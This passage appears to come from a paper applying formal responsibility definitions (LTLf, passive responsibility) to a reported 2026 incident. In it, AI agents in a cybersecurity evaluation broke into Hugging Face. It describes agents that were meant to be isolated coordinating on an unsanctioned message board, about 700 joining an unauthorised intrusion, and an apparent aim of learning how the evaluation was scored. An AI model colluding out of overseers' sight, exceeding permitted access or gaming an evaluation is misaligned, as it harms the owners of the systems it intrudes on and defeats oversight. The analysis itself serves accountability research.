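In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

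The table compares these findings with the inputs that the checks require.

| Input | Available? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Yes | "An agent eventually enters an outside system without permission" is a simple LTLf formula. |
| Record | In part | METR could count the agents that communicated and took part. A check needs each agent's moves in order, and what it had seen before each one. |
| Alternative moves | In part | An agent could have stayed off the message board or declined to join. A full list would be much longer. |
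| Environment specification | No | The assumption that the agents were isolated was false, and no agreed formula replaces it. |
| Strategies | No | The agents were language models, without a small finite description. |
| Which groups were sufficient | No | The number of participants doesn't show how many the break-in required. |
| Duties | In part | The message board was unsanctioned, but Audita would need a registered rule for each agent. |

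An investigator's choice for the missing specification, E, could determine the verdict by itself. If the investigator used the original assumption of isolation, no permitted environment could have produced a record in which the agents exchanged messages, so the LTLf definition would assign no passive responsibility to any of them.

Dropping that assumption leads to the opposite problem. Each agent's environment includes the other agents. If E allows them to respond in any way, one agent's refusal might have made all the others stop, so every participant bears weak passive responsibility for the break-in. But if the investigator holds the others' behaviour fixed and the attack didn't depend on any single agent, no agent bears that responsibility.

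This difficulty does not arise for a narrower outcome, such as a particular agent joining the attack. That agent could presumably have avoided joining whatever the others did, so an investigator could establish passive responsibility for joining from the record alone, one agent at a time. METR also concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. That may matter for blame, but none of these checks takes motive as an input.
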